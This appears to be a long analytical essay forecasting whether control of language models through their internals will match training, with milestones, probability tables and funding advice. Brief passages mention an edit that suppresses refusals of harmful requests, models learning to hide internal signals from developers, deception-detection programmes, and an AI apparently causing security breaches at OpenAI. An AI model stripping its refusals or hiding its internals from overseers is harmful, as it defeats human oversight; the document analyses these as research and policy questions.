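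Demonstrations mostly arrived when forecasters expected them, while tools that beat the alternatives came later or haven't come yet. Turner's team had working steering vectors in a language model within about two months of his forecast. Two years later, his trained vectors for Gemini lost their lead to examples in the prompt. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had a similar history. In 2024 Anthropic used one to make a chatbot that brought the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) notes that by the next year two large tests had found SAEs no better than simple baselines at detecting concepts or steering models.

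Early demonstrations can also look better than they are. In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda gave the example of ROME, which edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model gave train directions to Rome, so it seemed to have taken in the new fact. But Nanda thinks the edit adds a very strong new record without deleting the old one. If someone mentions loving the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, the edited model may answer Rome. A forecaster who scored the edit as a success in 2022 would have described the demonstration correctly but overestimated how precisely the edit controlled the model.

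There are exceptions in both directions. Most people expected a demonstration of the French vector, but the team couldn't produce one. Some methods, however, were competitive early. Turner and colleagues reported the best results up to then at turning negative text into positive text, though the task is narrow and most developers would now ask a chat model to do it.

Learned interventions are a more important exception. In 2024 Christopher Potts suggested to Casper that representation fine-tuning, the family that includes LoReFT, was already a competitive use of interpretability. Casper wasn't fully convinced, because he thought interpretability had inspired the method but contributed few specific insights. LoReFT then beat LoRA on AxBench in January 2025. So the delay mainly affected interventions derived directly from a model's internals, while learned interventions caught up with LoRA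 on some tasks fairly quickly. Casper's item 4 was about fine-tuning through SAE features, so it would not have covered this result even with a later deadline.

A list of failed predictions can also understate what a field has achieved, because forecasters may ask about the wrong use. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* argues that the disappointing tests of SAEs all involved acting on known concepts, and that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown ones. Orgad and colleagues describe how researchers found new ideas in the chess program AlphaZero that they could teach to grandmasters. Casper, generally a critic of interpretability, called that work perhaps the field's most impressive result. Neither case is an example of control, though it is hard to see how further training could have produced the AlphaZero result.

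The pattern also follows partly from how people word their questions. A demonstration needs only one success, and the researchers can choose which one to show. If a method works for one concept in five, a team that tries 13 concepts has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹³) of finding at least one that works. To be competitive, the method has to beat every serious alternative on a task that somebody else chose. If it has an even chance against each of four independent rivals, it beats them all about 6 per cent of the time. Forecasts about demonstrations would therefore come true sooner than forecasts about competitiveness, even if interpretability were progressing exactly as fast as everyone expected.

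Turner's team disclosed this kind of selection, saying that its examples were the best of three attempts and listing some vectors that had failed. Many papers disclose less, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers often judge interpretability methods by whether the results seem plausible, not by rigorous tests. Some demonstrations counted as successes in the table might fail such tests.

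The forecasts are a biased sample too. Turner wrote his questions after the maze results had impressed him, and the readers who answered had just read about those results. Casper wrote his as a critic of Anthropic's approach. Most of these people read the same forums. Nobody kept a list of forecasts from the start, so the ones people still discuss are probably more striking than average. The baselines that steering is compared with also changed, as prompting did on Gemini, and a forecast about steering alone would have missed that.

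Among these forecasts, only Casper's items 4, 6 and 10 and his later list dealt with anything close to competition between control through internals and training, and then only for SAEs. Casper gave items 4, 6 and 10 probabilities of 20, 25 and 5 per cent. If those probabilities were right and the items were independent, there was a 57 per cent chance that all three would fail, so their failure is no reason to think the true odds were lower than he believed. His later 60 per cent forecast is a clearer miss, but it is a single forecast by one person.

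The record also comes mostly from 2022 to 2025, when interpreting models took a lot of human effort. AI agents now describe neurons and audit models. Experts have tended to move their forecasts of AI progress in general earlier, bringing forward 21 of 32 milestones between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Faster research should help developers build competitive tools sooner, but it will also improve the prompts and training methods that those tools have to beat.

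## Milestones that would signal competitiveness, and how likely they are

Forecasts about competitiveness are easier to score if people agree beforehand on what counts as competitive. In 2024, along with his second set of predictions about SAEs, Stephen Casper sorted interpretability research into five tiers of rigour, which can serve as successive milestones.

At the lowest level, which Casper calls pontification, researchers look at their results and assert what they mean. In basic science, they use an interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, that comes true. In a toy demonstration, they do a useful type of task, but it may be simplified or chosen because the method works on it. Useful engineering requires using interpretability to do a useful task and showing convincingly that other machine learning techniques do it less well. The highest level, net safety benefit, also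 requires the tool to reduce risks more than it helps developers build more powerful systems.

Casper ranked Anthropic's Golden Gate chatbot, the classifier from which Marks and colleagues removed gender features, and a method for switching off refusals high among the toy demonstrations. He thought the chess concepts from AlphaZero only just qualified as useful engineering, and that nothing had reached the top level of his ranking.

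Competitiveness with training belongs on the fourth rung. The fifth concerns safety, which is a separate question because a method can beat training and still make models less safe. The edit that Glass and colleagues used to suppress refusals of harmful requests worked very well, and it would work equally well for an attacker. Casper expected interpretability to be better at removing abilities than adding them, which would favour defenders, but he had little confidence that laboratories would use it only for good.

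### Six milestones

People can still disagree about what counts as convincing on Casper's rungs. The milestones below are tests of useful engineering that an outsider could judge. The exact thresholds are a matter of choice, but they need to be set before the results come in.

| Milestone | Threshold | Judge | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering beats prompting | On a leading developer's model less than a year old, a stronger effect than the best prompt with no greater side effects, for at least 15 of 20 behaviours that outsiders choose | An outside evaluator with access to the model | Not met on small models |
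| Edits survive other edits | After 10,000 edits made one at a time, the model still gets 95% of the first 1,000 right in its own words, and does as well on rephrased questions as after localised fine-tuning | Anyone with an open model | Not met |
| Removal lasts | Starting from a finished model and using under a tenth of the compute of retraining, a removed subject takes as much training to restore as it takes to teach a model that trained on filtered data | A separate team of attackers | Not met |
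| Internals fix what training could not | A developer documents two failed attempts to train a fault away, one of them with new data; an intervention then at least halves the fault on tests the developer did not write | An outside evaluator | No clear case |
| Routine use | A developer documents that an intervention has been active in a released model for six months, and what happens without it | Anyone who reads the model's documentation | No clear case |
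| Guided training beats ordinary training | With equal data and compute, the guided run does better in three model families, and newly fitted probes work as well on its models as on the others | Teams that repeat the runs on open models | Gains on small models, but uneven |

The steering milestone requires 15 wins out of 20 because a method only as good as prompting would win that often by luck about 2 per cent of the time. SteerScope is the closest existing test, and no steering method passed it. In that test, Yang and colleagues chose one strength for each method using the same English prompts they then scored it on, which they admit may make the scores slightly optimistic. A single small language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded concept, relevance and fluency. In a stricter version, outsiders would hold back the final prompts and use several graders.

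In SteerScope, steering compared better with fine-tuning than with prompting. On the smaller model, supervised fine-tuning raised the concept grade by 1.17 and lowered relevance by 0.68, and 68 per cent of its overall improvement carried over to other languages. A-PSR, the strongest steering method, did better on all three measures. The comparison is rough because Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on only 20 concepts to save computing time, of which 13 count here, and 144 example answers per concept isn't much for this kind of training. Even so, prompting may prove harder to beat than fine-tuning.

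Editing is further from being competitive. After only 3,000 edits, AlphaEdit was far behind localised fine-tuning, so reaching the threshold would only make editing as good as an existing method.

To be competitive at removing dangerous knowledge, a method would have to work as well as training on filtered data. It could do better only where the filter let some dangerous text through. Distillation comes close to filtering in small experiments, but it is a form of training and uses more than a tenth of the compute.

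The repair milestone is the easiest to manipulate, since a developer could make two careless attempts at training and then claim that internals had succeeded. The fairest remedy is to give the training team as much extra time as the interpretability team gets. Anthropic's work on the Claude model that answered English prompts in Russian doesn't qualify, because the researchers used internal readings to find faulty training examples. It would count towards guided training if someone compared it with an audit that used only the data.

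Routine use is the simplest milestone to check. Anthropic's production monitors don't count because they read activations without changing them. The Google team that tried steering vectors on Gemini 1.5 went back to system prompts. A developer might use steering without disclosing it, so this milestone could be met some time before outsiders knew.

### Leading signs and publicity

Most news about interpretability will fall short of all six milestones. A forecaster can weigh such news by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the news if the method were about to become competitive divided by its probability if it weren't. If a company would announce a striking demonstration with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, the ratio is about 1.1, and the announcement should barely change the forecast.

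Cammarata's essay on readable neurons extends its claim to models with trillions of parameters, but Goodfire would have had reason to publish it even if readable neurons never led to better control. The essay's proposal to have AI agents run large numbers of experiments that test explanations of neurons could produce stronger evidence. If outsiders picked the neurons and Goodfire published the predicted effect of each intervention beforehand, the share of correct predictions would be an early sign of control.

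Natural language autoencoders are a better sign, but they make it more likely that internals will guide training, and are little evidence of whether interventions will replace it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and trained autoencoders for popular open models, so other teams can find out where the tool fails. Anthropic's use of interpretability to investigate real incidents supports the same conclusion. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what was going on inside a model when it acted. A company that has to explain an incident in public needs a tool that works outside demonstrations.

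Results that go against their publisher's interests also deserve extra weight. Google DeepMind's team had spent years on SAEs before it reported that simple probes beat them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team later decided to judge its work by measured progress on practical problems. This makes its future successes more informative, because it has committed itself to noticing failures.

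### Multiplying the steps

A forecast for an event that needs several things to happen can be built from the probability of each. Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that a leading developer adopts a learned intervention in place of some fine-tuning. The intervention first has to match fine-tuning in a fair test on a current model, which might have a probability of 0.6. Given that, it has to hold up in long tasks and on unfamiliar inputs, with probability 0.5. Given both, the developer has to decide that the change is worth the trouble, with probability 0.4. The result is

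0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12.

These figures are only for illustration, but changing them shows which disagreements matter.

| What changes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A fair test is easier to pass | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Results hold up better | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4 | 0.17 |
| Developers are keener to adopt | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Every step is 0.1 higher | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Every step is 0.1 lower | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.06 |

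Adding 0.2 to one step's probability raises the forecast most when that step is the least likely, which here is adoption. An error of 0.1 in the same direction at every step matters more than any single step, since it can halve the forecast or nearly double it.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. People often estimate the steps separately, which gives the wrong answer when the steps share a cause. Suppose there is an even chance that models' internals are fairly easy to work with. The three steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 if they are, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 if they aren't. The averages are the same as before, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. But the probability that all three steps succeed is 0.504 in the easy case and 0.006 in the hard one, which averages to 0.255. Multiplying the averages gives 0.12, less than half the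 correct figure.

Success at the first step is evidence for the easy case, so it makes the later steps more likely. After a fair test goes well, the chance that the results hold up rises from 0.5 to 0.65, and if they do, the chance of adoption rises from 0.4 to about 0.65. Success at one step can also make a later one less likely. A model that responds well to steering might respond even better to prompts, as Gemini 1.5 did after its upgrade, and its developer would then have less reason to adopt steering.

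A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. A developer might skip the public test and adopt a vector because it is convenient for one product. If that had an independent chance of 0.08, the total probability would be 1 − 0.88 × 0.92, or about 0.19.

### What automated research would change

Any forecast for the next few years also depends on how fast AI takes over AI research. The best public evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

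The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

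The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took the assessment as strong evidence that research is about to be automated. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 below 4 per cent. Other forecasters had also expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Forecasts about interpretability that assume a human pace of research could therefore be years too slow.

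Automation would less obviously favour interpretability over training. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour must have grown if AI progress has doubled in speed. Better models come from more computing power for training as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have grown by a factor of four to nine. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra settles on a factor of roughly ten, with a lot of uncertainty.

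The same kind of model can be applied to interpretability. Let the speed of research be

Lᵃ × C¹⁻ᵃ,

where L is the amount of labour, C is the computing power for experiments, and a is the importance of labour. Suppose a is 0.5 for research on training but 0.8 for interpretability, which has needed more human insight. With ten times the labour and no extra computing power, training research goes 10⁰·⁵ or 3.2 times as fast, and interpretability goes 10⁰·⁸ or 6.3 times as fast. Removing the labour bottleneck would then double interpretability's speed relative to training.

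That advantage depends on laboratories giving both fields the same increase in labour. If interpretability got four times as much labour and training research got ten times as much, interpretability would progress 4⁰·⁸ (3.0) times as fast and would fall slightly behind. Laboratories under competitive pressure seem likely to assign most of their automated researchers to whatever makes models more capable.

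If steering trails training by 10 points on some test, and steering gains 6 points a year while training gains 4, steering will catch up in five years.

| Effect of automation | Steering gains per year | Training gains per year | Years until steering catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Both go twice as fast | 12 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Steering three times, training twice as fast | 18 | 8 | 1 |
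| Steering twice, training three times as fast | 12 | 12 | Never |

If automation speeds up progress in steering and training equally, the outcome arrives sooner but doesn't change. If training was already improving faster, the gap also widens sooner. None of the published tests shows which field is improving faster, so automation is a reason for wider forecast ranges more than for optimism about steering.

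METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and some of the work on control through internals also has clear answers. An AI agent can try thousands of combinations of layer, strength and training loss for a steering vector and keep whichever scores best. Checking whether the vector makes a model honest in untested situations is much harder to automate. Learned interventions should therefore benefit from AI agents sooner than interventions that depend on understanding a model. Agents can also search for better training data and rewards in much the same way, so training would improve too.

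### Ranges for two dates

The forecasts below are all for the same event, a public comparison on a model less than a year old from a leading developer. The comparison must target a behaviour the developer wants to change. The method must do at least as well as the best available training, with equal side effects, and outsiders must confirm the result. If the method is itself training guided by the model's internals, it must beat training that ignores them.

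The figures are judgements. Each step assumes the earlier ones.

| Grade and date | Someone runs and publishes a fair test | The method succeeds | Outsiders confirm it | Product | Judged range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read off the model, end of 2027 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 3% | 1–6% |
| Read off the model, end of 2030 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 15% | 7–25% |
| Learned interventions, end of 2027 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 18% | 10–30% |
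| Learned interventions, end of 2030 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 45% | 30–60% |
| Guided training, end of 2027 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 34% | 20–50% |
| Guided training, end of 2030 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 65% | 50–80% |

Interventions read from the model's internals get low probabilities because they have done worse than learned ones almost everywhere, from image generation to SteerScope. The main reason they are not lower is that Shone and Dunlap steered successfully with vectors taken directly from neurons. If that also works for difficult behaviours, 25 per cent would be too low.

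Learned interventions have already matched or beaten LoRA in several tests on older models. The developer needs to find only one suitable behaviour, so success is fairly likely if anyone looks. But the earlier tests mostly measured how often a model mentions a concept, and the new comparison would include full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning done by experts. Much of the doubt about 2027 is whether anyone will run the comparison and publish it, since only a few companies have the models and they have commercial reasons to keep the results private. A forecaster who thinks the method would probably win could still reasonably give the event less than a 20 per cent chance.

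Guided training does best because it can build on whatever works in ordinary training, and because Anthropic and Google DeepMind both want results soon. It could still fall short if the gains remain as uneven as they were in Chen, Vyas and colleagues' experiments, or if models learn to satisfy the internal signal without improving.

The 2030 estimate for learned interventions is 45 per cent, the average of two cases treated as equally likely. If AI has largely automated AI research by the end of 2027, 55 per cent seems reasonable, because far more methods will have been tried. If not, 35 per cent seems about right. Lifland and colleagues would put more weight on the first case, but their main evidence is an assessment whose most important parts are not public.

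The event would be about half as likely if a learned intervention also had to beat the best prompt. The chance that intervening on internals will become developers' usual way of making most behavioural changes, ahead of ordinary training, is perhaps 1 or 2 per cent by the end of 2027 and 3 to 10 per cent by the end of 2030. Interventions would have to succeed on dozens of kinds of change, and developers would have to replace tools that work.

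### What should move the forecast

New evidence changes these figures through the likelihood ratio. If p is the current probability, the odds are p/(1 − p), and

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The 45 per cent forecast for learned interventions by 2030 is equivalent to odds of 0.82. Suppose the first fair test on a frontier model would favour the intervention with probability 0.72 if the milestone will be reached by then, and 0.18 if it won't. A win would have a likelihood ratio of 0.72/0.18 = 4, which would raise the odds to 3.3 and the probability to 77 per cent. A loss would have a ratio of 0.28/0.82, or about 0.34, and would lower the probability to 22 per cent. The chance of a win is about 42 per cent, so the average of the two updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, equals the original 45 per cent. A forecaster who expects the test to raise the probability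 on average should raise the forecast before the test.

The other ratios in the table are rougher judgements of the same kind.

| Observation | Forecast for the end of 2030 | Likelihood ratio | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A learned intervention matches training in the first fair frontier test | Learned | 4 | 45% | 77% |
| It clearly loses that test | Learned | 0.34 | 45% | 22% |
| A developer documents six months' use in a released model, with measured effects | Learned | 6 | 45% | 83% |
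| Nobody has published a fair test by the end of 2028 | Learned | 0.6 | 45% | 33% |
| A company presents a new demonstration on examples it chose | Learned | 1.1 | 45% | 47% |
| Vectors read from neurons match fine-tuning on behaviours that outsiders drew at random | Read off | 8 | 15% | 59% |
| Two teams find that training on internal signals makes remaining faults harder to detect | Guided | 0.4 | 65% | 43% |

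Another METR assessment showing faster research should widen the forecast ranges and bring forward the expected dates of results. It should raise the forecast for steering only if it also shows interpretability speeding up more than training, for example because laboratories are giving interpretability a larger share of their automated research.

Related observations shouldn't each count in full. If a learned intervention won a fair test and a developer then put it into a released model, multiplying the odds by 4 for the win and by 6 for the adoption would raise the forecast from 45 to 95 per cent. But developers would be much more likely to adopt a method that had just won such a test, so the adoption should raise the forecast less than it would on its own. With a ratio of 1.5 instead of 6, the adoption would raise the forecast from 77 per cent after the win to 83 per cent.

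## What the forecast means for laboratories and funders

Laboratories and funders have to set budgets before anyone knows which of these milestones will be reached. A low chance that control through internals will match training is not enough reason to stop funding research on it, because the decision also depends on how valuable success would be, who else is funding the work, and what a cheaper experiment could show first.

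### Where the money and people are

The large laboratories run their own interpretability teams and seldom disclose how much they spend on them. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's teams have turned towards practical safety work, while some OpenAI researchers were still trying to explain small models completely at the end of 2025.

Goodfire raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, from investors including Anthropic, according to its *Announcing our $50M Series A*. It raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Goodfire says its team includes founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

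In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for about four times that valuation. Sam Altman and other leaders at OpenAI spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, they discussed a possible acquisition or partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who argues that most neurons are readable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

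OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire as one of four outside groups that will assess OpenAI's models from within the company. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI describes Goodfire's main task as monitoring, debugging and aligning training runs, mostly to benefit OpenAI's researchers. He thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

A price of $5 billion is weak evidence that steering will match training. OpenAI seems to have wanted a diagnosis of what had gone wrong, and a buyer would also have been paying for scarce staff. Goodfire's own plans point towards guided training, since its *Intentional design* proposes using interpretability to guide training itself.

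### What funders ask for

Philanthropic grants are much smaller. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, planned to spend $40 million on technical AI safety across 21 research areas, with more available for good applications. An even split would give each area about $1.9 million. One of its favourite areas was applying knowledge of models' internals to realistic tasks, including steering and unlearning. In its call for applications, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that researchers had found few cases in which interpretability beat methods that don't use the model's internals.

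Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, invited proposals in 2026 for a pilot programme on detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour, offering $300,000 to $1 million per project. It suggested that good results could lead to a much larger investment. It also ran a broader call on trustworthy AI, whose second tier offered grants of up to about $5 million. Public funders include the UK AI Security Institute, which supports outside research on alignment.

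Of these calls, the Schmidt pilot comes closest to requiring that a method beat simple baselines. Schmidt Sciences wants interpretability tools that outperform methods without access to the weights, and is especially interested in steering that outperforms prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. It also welcomes negative results showing where fine-tuning consistently wins. But it doesn't formally require proposals to meet these aims, and none of its six selection criteria mentions baselines. In its area on new ways of finding features, Open Philanthropy considered comparison with existing techniques only "nice-to-have".

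Applicants can't promise to beat a baseline before doing the research, but a funder can require them to name the baselines, give those baselines a fair share of the tuning time, and publish the comparison whatever the result. Schmidt's broader call seems to move in this direction. According to Granted AI's listing of the call, proposals often fail because they describe vague methods instead of concrete experiments and baselines, or don't explain what anyone would learn if the project failed.

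The pilot is restricted to deception, so a study of whether steering can match training at changing a model's tone or format would not qualify. A study of sycophancy, one of the behaviours developers most want to change, probably would, because Schmidt Sciences counts agreeableness that overrides truthfulness as deceptive.

### Why a low probability does not settle the budget

Suppose a research programme costs 50 and has a 20 per cent chance of producing a method worth 200. Its average return is 0.2 × 200 = 40, which is 10 less than it costs, so a funder with no other information should turn it down.

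Now suppose a perfect test could show in advance whether the programme would succeed. The funder would pay for the programme only in the fifth of cases where it works, and would gain 150 each time. The average gain is

0.2 × (200 − 50) = 30.

Without the test, the funder's best choice is to do nothing and gain 0. The test is therefore worth up to 30, even though the programme is a bad investment on its own.

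Real tests sometimes give wrong results. The table shows the value of a test, before subtracting its cost, if the funder runs the programme only when the test is passed and a pass is strong enough evidence to justify it.

| Test | Chance of a pass if the programme would succeed | Chance of a pass if it would fail | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 100% | 0% | 30 |
| Careful comparison | 80% | 20% | 16 |
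| Weak comparison | 80% | 50% | 4 |
| Demonstration on chosen examples | 90% | 80% | 0 |

The careful comparison produces a pass 32 per cent of the time, and half of those passes are correct, so its value is 0.16 × 200 − 0.32 × 50 = 16. The demonstration is worth nothing because a pass raises the chance of success only from 20 to about 22 per cent, below the 25 per cent the programme needs to break even. A funder who would reject the programme without the demonstration should still reject it after a pass.

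These values assume that a failed test stops the programme, and they cover only one funder. If five funders faced the same decision, a perfect test would be worth 150 to them together, but no single funder would pay more than 30. A test that cost 60 might never happen unless they shared the expense, which is a good reason for philanthropic funders to pay for tests and publish the results.

The programme's payoff may also be larger than it looks, because a method that never matches training can still help developers find faults in models. If a failed programme left behind tools worth 15, the average return would be 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 15 = 52, and the programme would just pay for itself. Much of what interpretability has achieved so far is help of this kind. But almost any project can claim a useful by-product, so a funder should ask which tool would remain and who would use it.

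Neglect matters because extra money usually does less in a field that already has a lot. Suppose doubling spending on training research adds 10 units of value, while doubling spending on comparing methods adds only 2. If training research already has $1 billion and comparisons have $10 million, another $1 million adds about 0.014 units when spent on training research and 0.275 when spent on comparisons, about 19 times as much. Goodfire's funding suggests that interpretability as a whole is no longer very neglected, but work that fairly compares interpretability methods with training on current models still is.

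A weaker method can also be useful if it fails on different cases. Suppose training removes 900 of a model's 1,000 faults. A second training method that also removes 900 adds nothing if it leaves the same 100. An intervention that removes only 40 per cent of faults, including 40 per cent of those that training misses, would reduce the 100 to 60.

It isn't clear how many methods of controlling a model through its internals would catch faults that training misses. A learned intervention that uses the same examples and loss as fine-tuning will probably miss many of the same faults. An intervention derived directly from the model's internals is more likely to fail in different cases, but less likely to perform as well as training. A laboratory that wants a method to back up training should therefore measure how well it corrects the faults that training left behind, and give less weight to its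 average score.

### If training stays ahead

In this case, a laboratory should make most behavioural changes through better data, rewards and prompts. It should keep an interpretability team large enough to investigate incidents and audit models before release, but would have little reason to build software to serve steering vectors to millions of users. The team's success would depend on how many faults it found that other checks missed, and how often its findings led to a better training run.

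Funders should stop supporting steering as a rival to fine-tuning, and they should publish the comparisons behind that decision so that others don't repeat the work. The money could go to questions about training that companies have less reason to answer in public, such as why some examples change a model's behaviour broadly while others change it only in similar situations. For models with public weights, research on filtering and distillation would be a better use of money than more attempts to locate and delete knowledge.

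### If internals catch up

A laboratory would then try learned interventions first for changes where comparisons had shown that they work, and still use training for the rest. It would need to record every active intervention, test how they interact, and repeat those tests after each round of training, because training can undo an intervention.

Easy, precise control through a model's internals would also help people who want to remove safeguards, especially from models that anyone can download. Funders would therefore have a more urgent need to support defences, and outside evaluators who can check what a company's interventions do. If only a few companies had the best tools, a funder could pay for versions that work on open models, but those versions would help attackers too.

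### If the two merge

Guided training has the best chance in the forecasts, and Goodfire's work at OpenAI is an early example of it. A laboratory that expects this outcome should put some of its interpretability researchers on its training teams, where they can affect the data and rewards before the most expensive runs begin. A separate group should audit the finished model with methods the training team hasn't used. The laboratory should also record which internal signals influenced each run, so the auditors know which ones to distrust.

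Funders would help most here by paying for the computing power to test whether training on internal signals makes the remaining faults harder to see. Because a company that relies on the method has a reason to want a reassuring answer, independent teams could run the experiment on open models.

### Spending that makes sense in every case

A shared comparison on large models is the clearest example of work that would be useful whichever method performs best. If training does, a laboratory avoids years of work on the wrong tools. If an intervention does, the laboratory learns where to use it, and if guided training does, it learns which signals help. The comparison would be a poor investment only if it cost too much, came too late, or could not change anyone's plans.

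Access is the main obstacle to comparing steering with training. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says its embedded assessors can receive model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data where an assessment needs them. The comparison would need much the same. A laboratory could provide the access and computing power while a funder paid an outside team, with the tests and the right to publish agreed before work began. If no laboratory agreed, the team could use a large open model. Cammarata has studied neurons in Kimi K3, for example, so outsiders are no longer limited to small models. The result would be less convincing to a laboratory than a test on its own model, but far better than another comparison on Gemma 2.

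The comparison should include questions that neither side has seen. Schmidt Sciences has announced a competition in which red teams and blue teams work blind, so the blue teams have to reveal deceptive behaviour they don't know about in advance. A similar design would suit control if a separate team chose the behaviours and held back the final tests.

Tests for side effects, collections of models with known hidden faults, and tools for searching training data would also be useful whichever method turns out to work better. People who can both train models and study their internals would be useful too, because they could switch between the two as results came in. Fellowships are one way to find them, and Anthropic's programme has produced some of the most informative work on neurons and unlearning.

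Other spending is much riskier. Software for running thousands of steering vectors in a product would pay off mainly if control through internals became competitive with training. New versions of SAEs would be hard to justify without evidence that they improve monitoring or control, and Schmidt Sciences excludes work on SAE training objectives that doesn't measure such improvements.

### The case for long-term basic research

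Funding only such tests would favour methods that already work. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues for riskier, longer-term research in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), a personal reply to colleagues who had turned to practical work. He wants to fully understand how neural networks work, though he accepts that this may be impossible.

Gao compares studying a model's behaviour with debugging a program by printing messages as it runs. Each message gives little information, and many of them together can still mislead the programmer, whereas a proper debugger can show several wrong assumptions at once. Changing settings until the program runs again also gives no warning of later failures. He thinks researchers who know why an alignment method works will have a better idea of when it might fail on future systems, which may look very different from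 current ones.

Gao argues that this research can measure its progress, which matters to a funder. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanations and see how much worse the model performs. They can also remove everything outside the circuit that supposedly produces a behaviour and check whether the behaviour remains. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures. Gao sees this as room for improvement, and suggests that the field start with weaker measures and work towards stronger ones.

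His main evidence of progress is a comparison of circuits. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model using more than two dozen attention heads, with over 1,500 channels in total, and left the feed-forward layers unexplained. Gao and his colleagues have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity using about half a dozen channels and neurons. They trained new models with sparse connections to do this, so the comparison is not exact. He admits the approach can't scale to the largest models, but hopes researchers would learn from a fully understood GPT-1 how to build an understandable GPT-2.

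One critic replied, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott had argued, that a model contains more detail than a person can hold. The critic added that answering even one narrow question perfectly would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. But the critic liked most of the research Gao described and wanted it in the overall portfolio, so the two may disagree more about the goal than about what to fund. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the two camps, and credits practical researchers with seeing that ideas must be tested against real behaviour and data.

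A more sympathetic reader warned that models could learn to hide any internal signal that developers optimise against. A deeper understanding of the model might let developers correct the cause of a fault instead, and might be harder for the model to evade. The reader thought a research agenda was promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

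These are good reasons to fund some basic research, but weak evidence that steering will soon match fine-tuning. The past benefits of such research have often gone to training. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes how Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of studying an image network in 2013 to find a better network. Funders also have reason to be selective. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for proposals to build more transparent architectures, a category close to Gao's sparse models, because the subject had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability".

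A sensible compromise would be to give basic research a fixed share of the budget for several years and judge it by measures like Gao's. Requiring it to beat fine-tuning every year would end most of it early, including the parts that might eventually work. Philanthropic funders can wait more easily than laboratories because they don't have a model to release in the next few months.

### The case for moving staff to training

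The opposite argument is that interpretability researchers would do more good by improving training now. Developers already know how to use a better data set, and it can improve every copy of the next model. Training on only 3 million tokens of Anthropic's ethical-advice examples greatly reduced misbehaviour. A talented researcher who spends two years getting a steering vector to match LoRA might instead have found several improvements of that size. Those two years are especially valuable if AI research is about to speed up.

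This argument is strong for people who mainly work on steering as a replacement for fine-tuning. A laboratory can reassign some of them without abandoning interpretability, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* already defines its proposed work broadly enough to include much that isn't mechanistic interpretability.

The forecast is weaker as a reason to close an interpretability team. If a laboratory has 20 interpretability researchers and 400 people working on training, moving 10 of the researchers to training halves the interpretability team and increases the training staff by only 2.5 per cent. They may also be worse at training work than at interpretability. The laboratory might need them back at short notice, because investigating a breach requires people who already know how to study the model, as OpenAI's talks with Goodfire suggest.

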